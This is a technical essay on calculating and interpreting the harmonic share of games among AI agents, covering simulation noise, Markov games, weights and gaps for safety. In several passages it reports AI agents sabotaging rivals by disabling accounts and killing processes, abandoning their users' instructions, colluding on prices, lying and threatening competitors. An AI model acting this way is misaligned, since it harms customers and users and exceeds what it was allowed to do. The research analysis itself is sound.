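To calculate a harmonic share for real AI agents, we need a list of actions or whole policies for each agent, every agent's payoff for every combination of them, and a set of weights. The calculation usually takes little compute, but it is hard to get payoffs and weights that describe the agents accurately.

### The cost of the calculation

*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* finds the potential part by multiplying the incentive flow by a square matrix with one row and one column per edge. With N players and m actions each, the number of entries grows as N²m^(2N+2). With five actions each, the matrix has 10,000 entries for two players, about 560,000 for three and 25 million for four. Preparing the largest matrices took two to three minutes, but each can be reused for every game with the same number of players and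 actions.

Lin and colleagues state a route that avoids the matrix if all N players have the same number of actions, K:

1. From each player's payoff, subtract its average over that player's own actions.
2. Add up the results for all players to get a single function g.
3. Split g into a part g₁ that depends on single actions, a part g₂ that depends on combinations of two players' actions, and so on.
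4. Take the average square of each part over all profiles, divide it by the number of players involved, add up the results and multiply by K^(N+1). This is the potential energy.

The two energies together equal K^(N+1) times the sum of the average squares from step 1. In the junction game, step 1 gives ¼x + ¼xy for one vehicle and ¼y − ¼xy for the other. The xy terms cancel in g, leaving ¼x + ¼y, which has an average square of ⅛. The potential energy is therefore 8 × ⅛ = 1 and the total is 8 × (⅛ + ⅛) = 2, as before.

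With four players and seven actions each, the matrix has 830 million entries, while averaging takes at most a few hundred thousand arithmetic steps. If players have different numbers of actions, we can still solve for the potential on the nodes. Lin and colleagues solved such a system for their eight-vehicle junction, which has 6,561 profiles and 52,488 edges.

The payoff table grows under every method, and the growth is worst when each action is a whole strategy. A bidder with four possible values and four possible bids has 4⁴ = 256 strategies. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* keeps only the 35 in which a higher value never leads to a lower bid. This restriction is sensible for auctions, but it can change the score because the split gives every listed strategy equal weight.

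### Payoffs from simulation

Researchers estimate the payoff of one neural network against another by running the agents together in a simulator many times and averaging the results, because nobody can write the payoff down directly. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys this approach and calls the resulting table an empirical game. Each action in the game is either a whole policy or a style of play that the analyst has identified from the agents' behaviour, as in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025).

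The number of strategy combinations quickly becomes a problem. One of the earliest studies that Wellman and colleagues describe had up to twenty agents with three strategies each, which gives about 3.5 billion profiles. If the agents are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, which leaves 231 profiles. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) used 500 simulations per profile, which would mean 115,500 runs for these 231. The paper also found that modeling some of the game's order of moves and chance events gives more accurate payoffs from the same number of simulations. But if the environment changes, the analyst needs a whole new payoff table, as *Learning Parameterized Families of Games* (2023) points out.

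Records of deployed agents are a poor basis for estimating the incentive flow. Each number in the flow compares two profiles that differ in one agent's policy, and agents in normal use may produce only one of the two.

The estimate depends on the choice of policies as much as on the accuracy of the payoffs. Many studies start with a few policies and use interim results to decide which to add and which profiles to simulate. This saves work when the aim is to find an equilibrium, but the harmonic share is calculated from every profile and changes with the set of policies. For example, a game with only rock, paper and scissors has a harmonic share of 1, and adding a fourth policy that beats all three lowers it to ⅔.

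### Noise adds harmonic energy

For a two-by-two game, we can calculate how much harmonic energy the random errors in simulated payoffs add on average. The true harmonic energy is 4(k₁ − k₂)². Suppose each payoff is an average over n independent runs, and payoffs vary between runs with standard deviation σ. Each interaction is a sum of four payoffs with plus or minus signs, divided by four, so its error has variance σ²/(4n). If the two agents' errors are independent, then

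average estimated harmonic energy = 4(k₁ − k₂)² + 2σ²/n.

The second term is positive even if k₁ = k₂. The estimated potential energy rises too, by 6σ²/n on average.

For example, suppose two agents each win or lose 1 per run, and each wins 55% of the time if they choose the same action and 45% if they don't. Both interactions are 0.1, so the true harmonic energy is 0 and the potential energy is 0.16. The last column divides the average harmonic energy by the average total.

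| Runs per profile | Average harmonic energy | Average potential energy | Apparent harmonic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The bias also depends on whether the agents' errors are correlated. If both agents receive the same reward and we measure it in the same runs, their errors are identical and cancel in k₁ − k₂, so noise adds no harmonic energy. In a zero-sum game where we measure both rewards in the same runs, the errors are opposites, and noise adds twice as much harmonic energy as it would if the errors were independent.

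If each agent has m policies and the errors are independent, the added harmonic energy is mσ²/n times the dimension of the harmonic part. For four agents with seven policies each, that is about 41,000σ²/n.

We can correct for this by estimating σ² from the runs and subtracting the expected bias. We can instead run two independent batches and replace (k₁ − k₂)² with the product of their estimates of k₁ − k₂, which is correct on average. Either corrected energy can be negative by chance, and the ratio of two corrected energies can still be slightly biased.

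### Games that unfold over time

Most AI agents act repeatedly in an environment that their actions change. A Markov game models this with a set of states. In each state, the agents' actions determine their immediate payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state, and the policy's value is the expected total payoff, usually with later payoffs discounted by a factor γ per step.

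Calculating the harmonic share separately for each state can give a completely wrong answer. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, give an example with two states. In the first, agent A receives 2 and agent B receives nothing. In the second, the payoffs are reversed. The state stays the same if the agents choose matching actions and changes if they don't. Neither agent can affect its immediate payoff, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. But A wants to be in the first state and B in the second, so they are playing matching pennies over which state comes next. If play starts in the first state and ends after one such choice, the harmonic share is exactly 1.

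Leonardos and colleagues define a Markov potential game by applying the usual condition to values: whenever one agent changes its policy, its value must change by the same amount as a common function. Games that are potential in every state can fail this test even if the agents broadly agree. In another of their examples, two agents play a version of the battle of the sexes and stay in that state only if both choose a particular action. They do so with probabilities p and q. Each agent's value is then

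(φ + u) / (1 − γpq),

where φ is the potential of a single round and u is the agent's nonstrategic payoff. In a single round, the agent can't affect u. Over time, it can affect how often it receives u, because p depends on its own policy. A payoff that was nonstrategic in each state has become an incentive.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two agents play ten rounds with the usual payoffs and each choose one of three policies. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move. The table shows Row's total payoff.

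| | Column: always cooperate | Column: always defect | Column: tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Row: always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Row: tit for tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Each round on its own has a harmonic share of 0, but this game has a share of 0.68. Its harmonic part is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 7.5, in which always defecting beats always cooperating, always cooperating beats tit for tat, and tit for tat beats always defecting. Without tit for tat, the share would be 0 again. Similarly, *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that a multi-stage Prisoner's Dilemma is not a Markov potential game, although its rewards have a potential in every state.

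The reverse can happen too. Leonardos and colleagues describe a Markov potential game with a zero-sum state. The next state gives each agent what the other has just received, adjusted for discounting, so both end up with the same total. Potential states do guarantee a potential for the whole game in some simple cases, such as when the agents' actions don't affect the next state.

### Approximate potentials

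*BSDE Approach for α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games* (2025) notes that most dynamic games are not Markov potential games. Researchers have therefore turned to approximate versions. In *Markov α-Potential Games*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) look for the function that best predicts how an agent's value changes when only that agent changes its policy. The number α is that function's largest error over all agents, states and policy changes. If a joint policy brings the function within ε of its maximum, no agent can gain more than α + ε by changing its own policy.

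Guo and colleagues prove that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such an α. Calling a game "α-potential" is therefore informative only if α is also given, since α can be arbitrarily large, as *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) warns. *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) interprets α as a measure of how far a game is from having an exact potential. α reflects only the largest error, whereas harmonic energy adds up errors over the whole game. α needs no weights, but a single policy change that no agent would ever make can determine its value.

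Calculating α is also difficult. Guo and colleagues obtain an upper limit on α by solving an optimisation problem with finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints, one for each possible change of policy. They also derive simple formulas for special cases. If all agents share a team reward apart from individual differences of at most κ, then α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)². With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 20. It is uninformative if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, because no agent's value can then change by more than 20. In their numerical example with κ = 0.1, the estimated α grows much more slowly with γ than the formula's limit does.

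Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, studies learning by agents that see the state and their own costs but not each other's policies or costs. The paper bounds how much an agent could gain by deviating, averaged over T rounds of learning. If the agents hold their policies fixed while they collect data, one term of this bound shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4). If they update after every step, it shrinks as T^(−2/15), so reducing it tenfold takes about 30 million times as many steps. Other terms, including one for α, do not shrink as T grows. *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* (2026) studies how approximate potentials behave as the number of players grows without limit.

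### Which profiles should count

The standard split counts every profile equally, including those that the agents never reach. Suppose we add a third action to matching pennies that makes the player who takes it lose 100 and gives the other player nothing. No sensible agent would use it, but the harmonic share falls from 1 to 0.0002, because the incentive to avoid the action now makes up almost all of the incentive flow.

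We could instead weight each action by how often the agents use it. If each agent takes the costly action once in a million rounds and otherwise tosses a fair coin, the harmonic share is 0.99. But the score now depends on the agents' current behaviour. In ordinary matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities that Row and Column show heads, and let A = 4p(1 − p) and B = 4q(1 − q). With these weights,

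harmonic share = 2AB/(A + B).

The share is 1 if both agents show heads 50% of the time, 0.36 at 90%, and 0.04 at 99%. The game is the same in each case. A developer who saw the share fall during training could conclude that the agents' incentives were becoming more aligned, when the agents had only become more predictable.

Abdou and colleagues' construction also requires every weight to be positive, so we would have to give unused actions some small weight. And if weights apply to each agent's actions separately, they treat the agents' choices as independent. For example, two cars that always take turns at a junction may each go first half the time. Separate weights would give a collision, which never happens, as much weight as either car going first.

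Lin and colleagues discuss the same choice of weights for log-linear learning. Equal weights suit players who choose almost at random, because such players visit all profiles about equally often. Players who respond strongly to payoffs spend most of their time near equilibria, where a common objective may predict their choices better than one would expect from the harmonic share. Equal weights are therefore better for describing the game's rules, while visited-profile weights are better for predicting agents that will keep behaving as they do now. Comparisons across training should use weights fixed in advance.

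### Whose payoffs to use

A simulator usually records the reward that the developer used in training. A trained agent may not pursue that reward in new situations, and its user may have yet another goal. A harmonic share based on users' payoffs describes the incentives the users would have if they chose the policies themselves. It predicts the agents' behavior only if the agents pursue their users' goals.

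If we don't know an agent's goals, we can try to infer them from its choices. This is easier for the harmonic share than for measures that use whole payoffs, because the share depends only on what each agent gains by changing its own action. Under the log-linear model, the log-odds of two actions give this gain only up to an unknown scale factor. An agent that responds ten times as sharply as another therefore appears to have ten times as much at stake. A language model's sampling temperature has the same effect, since halving it doubles the log-odds of every choice between single tokens.

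We can infer even less from consistent behaviour. Suppose two agents with two actions each always choose the same profile, and we assume that each would lose by deviating. That rules out an improvement cycle, so the harmonic share must be below ¾, but it could be anywhere from 0 up to that limit. To narrow the range, we would have to change one agent's action and watch how the other responds. Even then, if the other agent always gives the same response, we learn which action it prefers, but not by how much.

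## What the measure misses for safety

To be useful for judging whether AI agents are safe together, the harmonic share must be high in the games where they could do damage. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides failures among AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to, as when competing sellers keep prices high.

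*Institutional AI* (2026) points out that these failures need different remedies. Common standards and better communication can prevent miscoordination, because agents that miscoordinate are failing to get what they want. Conflict and collusion are harder to prevent, because they can result from agents competently pursuing their own payoffs.

### Miscoordination and poor equilibria

Agents with identical payoffs always have a harmonic share of 0, so the share cannot detect miscoordination between them. Hammond and colleagues give an example with two copies of GPT-3.5, an old language model. They trained one copy to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, a convention they attribute to India. Although both copies were trying to let the vehicle through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with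 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

Agents can also coordinate on the worse of two options. Suppose two agents share a reward of 10 if both use a new data format, 6 if both use the old one, and 0 if they use different ones. The shared reward is the potential. If both start by using the new format less than 37.5% of the time, the old format gives each a higher average reward, so plain continuous learning leads both to the old one. The potential rises throughout but stops at a local peak of 6. Nothing cycles and neither agent can gain by switching alone, so this outcome would pass a check for stability.

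The incentive flow also includes only changes by one player at a time, but copies of one AI model often change together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents building a game, 18 of which gave a code branch exactly the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward. The graph of the game has no edge for such a joint move. It also cannot represent the opposite argument, which Hammond and colleagues attribute to some decision theorists, that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate because the copy will probably do the same.

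In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs.

We can model the queue as a game in which each agent either waits its turn or floods. If the agents are interchangeable, an agent's gain from flooding depends only on how many others flood. Adding up these gains, one flooder at a time, gives a potential. The harmonic share is therefore 0 for any number of agents, as it is in every symmetric game with two actions per player.

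### Conflict and threats

Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict almost reverses the scale from aligned to opposed interests. Matching pennies has a harmonic share of 1, but none of its outcomes counts as a conflict, because any change that helps one player hurts the other. The only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a conflict, although the game's harmonic share is 0.

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, use a test that does pick out the dilemma. They define an agent as in conflict with its group when the change that most improves its own return would lower the group's average, as defecting does.

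Threats are a more serious omission. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Column: swerve | Column: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game is symmetric, so it has an exact potential, which is 0 if both drivers swerve, 1 if only one does and −8 if they crash. It has two pure equilibria, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel first will get their preferred equilibrium, because the other then loses 1 by swerving and 10 by going straight. If both lock their wheels at the same moment, they crash. The harmonic share would still be 0 if each driver lost a million in a crash.

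Hammond and colleagues expect AI agents to make such commitments easier. A threat is more credible if no human can call it off, which gives each side a reason to hand the decision to a machine. Their historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. They also warn of "commitment races", in which parties rush to bind themselves to incompatible demands.

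Making a game more dangerous can even lower its score. Matching pennies starts at 1, but its score falls if both players lose an extra 20 when both show tails.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row: tails** | −1, 1 | −19, −21 |

The extra loss is the same for both players, so it adds 800 to the potential energy and nothing to the harmonic energy, which stays at 16. The harmonic share falls from 1 to 16/816, or about 0.02. If the shared loss were 200, the share would be 0.0002.

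Row now does better with heads whatever Column does, so Column shows tails and wins every round. In the original game, each player averaged 0. Showing tails makes the disaster possible and leaves Row to avoid it, but it remains Column's best choice as long as Row shows tails by mistake in fewer than one round in twelve. If Row makes that mistake in one round in twenty, the disaster happens in one round in twenty.

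Harmonic energy would at least still register the original contest here. It would not help in Chicken, which has none.

Tests of language models use many games of this kind. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, and they reached the best outcome for the group in only 61%. Both models cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas. The prospect of catastrophe in Chicken seemed to deter even models that often defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Models did well in simple coordination games but struggled with Stag Hunt, where a joint venture has the highest payoff but fails if only one player joins. The standard versions of these four games all have a harmonic share of 0, so the share could not have predicted which of them would cause trouble. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two versions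 of Chicken, one with a worse crash, to test whether the stakes affect how much risk models take, but the share is 0 for both.

Anthropic also studied a conflict closer to real work. Three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without initially knowing about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

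The harmonic share of this fight depends on how we model it as a game. If each agent either keeps fighting or backs down, and all have the same stakes, the game is symmetric with two actions and the share is 0. If we instead model just two agents fighting over whose version runs next, where one wants to keep the current version and the other wants to change it, the game is matching pennies and the share is 1.

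Neither number explains the results. With Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a truce in 98% of episodes, sometimes after one had locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or did not end at all. The task was the same, so the difference must come from how the models responded to it.

### Collusion and the people it harms

Suppose two agents each earn 1 from a deal that costs a third person 100. The agents agree completely, so the harmonic share is 0. Adding the person as a third player doesn't change this, because a player with no choice to make has only one action and therefore no edges in the graph. The person's loss is entirely nonstrategic, so the incentive flow would be the same if the deal cost that person nothing.

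Customers are often in this position. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a model with two sellers. If a seller charges p and its rival charges q, the seller's profit is

(p − c)(a − bp + dq),

where c is the cost per unit and the second bracket is the number of units sold. The only term that involves both prices is dpq, apart from a nonstrategic one. It is the same for both sellers, so the game has an exact potential. To see what this leaves out, take a = 10, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 1. The table shows one seller's profit at two prices.

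| | Rival charges $4 | Rival charges $5.50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges $4** | 18 | 22.50 |
| **Seller charges $5.50** | 13.50 | 20.25 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round both sellers charge $4, which is the equilibrium even if they can choose any price. Their joint profit is highest if both charge $5.50. Customers then pay 37.5% more and buy 25% less than at $4, but the game represents them only as a formula for sales, so the table omits their loss.

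Keppo and colleagues then had language model agents set prices, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the formula that determined sales. The prompt specified how much weight to give future profits. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. With two sellers, the competitive price was about $1.47 and the price that would maximise their joint profit was about $1.92.

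| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The most informative comparison is between the first two rows. Their costs and customers are the same, so they have the same payoff table for a single round, and any number calculated from it is also the same. Yet one pair competes and the other charges 22% more. The experiment's sales formula differs from the model's, so its game may have a small harmonic part, but this does not affect the comparison.

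The last row overstates how effective competition was. The published percentages compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers, but that price falls as sellers are added. With the paper's standard settings, its formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31 for five sellers. The lowest offer in their final round was therefore still about 15% above the competitive level.

Keppo and colleagues confirmed their main findings with GPT-5-mini, and found that instructions to avoid collusion affect the agents' behaviour. In earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues, described in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents reached high prices without any instruction to collude. When the experimenters inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning, its prices rose significantly, which suggests that such worries are one reason prices stay high.

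More recent models collude explicitly if they can. Anthropic gave between three and eight Claude agents the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by round 3, and those without one used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic does not report the resulting price levels, so the experiment by Keppo and colleagues is better evidence of how large the effect can be.

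Evidence also comes from real markets, though from simpler software. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing algorithms in 2017. In markets with two stations, adoption raised margins by 28%.

### Repeated play and commitments

Patience matters because a seller that expects to meet its rival again can punish a price cut. Suppose both sellers in the model charge $5.50 until someone charges less, and then charge $4 forever. Cutting the price gains a seller 22.50 − 20.25 = 2.25 in the first round and loses it 20.25 − 18 = 2.25 in every later round. If δ is the value of a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now, collusion can last if

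δ ≥ (22.50 − 20.25) / (22.50 − 18) = 0.5.

If the rival notices a cut only with probability ρ, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.67 when the rival notices half the time. This agrees with the lower prices that Keppo and colleagues found when one agent could not see the other's prices. But the one-round payoff table does not include δ or ρ.

Putting whole policies into the table does not reliably solve the problem. If each seller chooses between always charging $4 and the policy of punishing price cuts, the game is again symmetric with two actions, so its harmonic share is 0 for every δ. The potential does change, and above δ = 0.75 it is highest when both sellers collude. The patient agents in the experiment had δ = 0.95, so in this simple version their potential is highest at the outcome customers would like least.

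Commitments can change behaviour just as much. Suppose A can do damage that lowers B's payoff by 10 and its own by 1, and B can pay A 1. Neither agent's gain from its own choice depends on what the other does, so both interactions are zero and the harmonic share is 0. A has no reason to do the damage, and B has no reason to pay. But if A can bind itself to do the damage unless B pays, B should pay, even though the value of each outcome is unchanged.

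If we replace the unconditional damage in A's list of actions with the conditional threat, the harmonic share becomes 0.24, about average for a random two-by-two game. The new table has one equilibrium in which A threatens and B pays, and another in which A makes no threat and B refuses. Which one occurs depends on whether A can commit first, and the table does not include that.

The measure can miss remedies as well as threats. Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 3. A player who would have gained 1 or 2 by defecting now loses 2 or 1, so both players cooperate, but the harmonic share stays at 0.

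In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let language models write their own contracts. Two agents cross a board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue ones, so they often need each other's help. In one version, an agent promises to supply chips for some of its partner's later steps but can break the promise. A contract makes the promise binding, for example by transferring the chips automatically.

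Across six models and 80 boards, contracts could produce more cooperation than trading alone. The agents did poorly when only one of them could reach the goal without help. An agent that needs no help has little to gain from keeping a promise, so binding promises matter most in this case.

Some of the Mythos 5 agents in Anthropic's programming conflict invented their own commitment. They held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their claim to the program. This ended the fight peacefully, but it meant that two of the three agents abandoned their users' instructions. Anyone calculating the measure from the agents' payoffs would have to decide whether those payoffs still included following the instructions.

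### Goals that shift in training

The payoff table treats each agent's goals as fixed, but training can change them. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects the side effects to depend on the kind of multi-agent training. Agents trained to assist other agents may defer too readily to a group. Agents rewarded for their share of the credit may exaggerate their contributions or hide their work so that others can't use it. Competitive training may encourage threats and exploitation.

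Most of this is prediction, but Anderson gives one documented case, from Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending businesses. After training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened its rivals. Anthropic left this training out of a later model, Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. A harmonic share calculated from the simulated profits would be the same for both models, because the training changed the agents and not the market.

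Recalculating the share with the agents' new goals may not help either. Suppose training teaches each driver in Chicken to value its own payoff minus the other's. A crash is then worth 0 to both, because neither comes out ahead. If only one driver goes straight, that driver gets 2 and the other gets −2. Each driver now does better by going straight whatever the other does, so they crash and lose 10 each in the original payoffs.

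The drivers' new goals are exactly opposed, but the game is still symmetric, so the harmonic share is 0 before and after training. Even if the drivers are not fully competitive, going straight becomes the better choice in every case once each driver dislikes the other's gains more than 82% as much as it values its own.

### Where the harmonic part gives useful warning

The harmonic part is informative when the cycling itself causes the harm. Suppose two sellers with no costs can each charge $3, $4 or $5. Each has five loyal customers who buy at any of these prices. Another six customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The table shows one seller's profit.

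| | Rival charges $3 | Rival charges $4 | Rival charges $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges $3** | 24 | 33 | 33 |
| **Seller charges $4** | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| **Seller charges $5** | 25 | 25 | 40 |

The best reply to $5 is $4, and the best reply to $4 is $3. But against a rival that charges $3, a seller does best by giving up the bargain hunters and charging its loyal customers $5. Prices fall step by step, jump back up and start to fall again, so there is no pure equilibrium.

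The harmonic share is 0.84, compared with an average of 0.33 for random games of this size. The harmonic part is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of $4, in which a price of $3 beats $4, $4 beats $5 and $5 beats $3. The split correctly identifies both the cycle and the size of the incentives behind it. This would be useful to an operator who needs stable prices, before deploying learning agents in the market.

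The calculation has to model the choices the agents actually make. Second-price auctions, for example, are designed so that bidding one's true value is always best, and simple learners settle on stable bids in them. But Hammond and colleagues cite research in which companies' automated bidding agents fail to settle at the true values, so the auction loses its main advantage. Analysing the bids alone could miss this, so we would have to treat the instructions each company gives its bidding agent as the actions.

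Rotation between networks that train together is a similar hazard, and one that the developer can correct.

Other kinds of instability don't show up in the harmonic part. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues note that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to this "flash crash" but did not cause it. In a crash, traders sell because others are selling. If interchangeable traders can each sell or hold, the game has a potential, so its harmonic share is 0, but sales can still prompt more sales until everybody has sold. A warning system based on cycles would therefore need a separate check for this kind of feedback.

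Removing a cycle can also hurt people outside the game. If the two sellers in the last example agreed to charge $5, prices would be stable, and each seller's profit would rise from about $28 in the mixed equilibrium to $40. But buyers would face an average listed price of $5, up from about $3.70.

Keppo and colleagues observed something similar when they paired a language model with a Q-learning agent, a simpler program that learns the value of each price by trial and error. The two did not settle within 1,000 rounds, but customers fared better than they did with two patient language models, whose prices ended 22% above the competitive level. The mixed pair's prices ended only 2% above that level if the Q-learning agent had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning.
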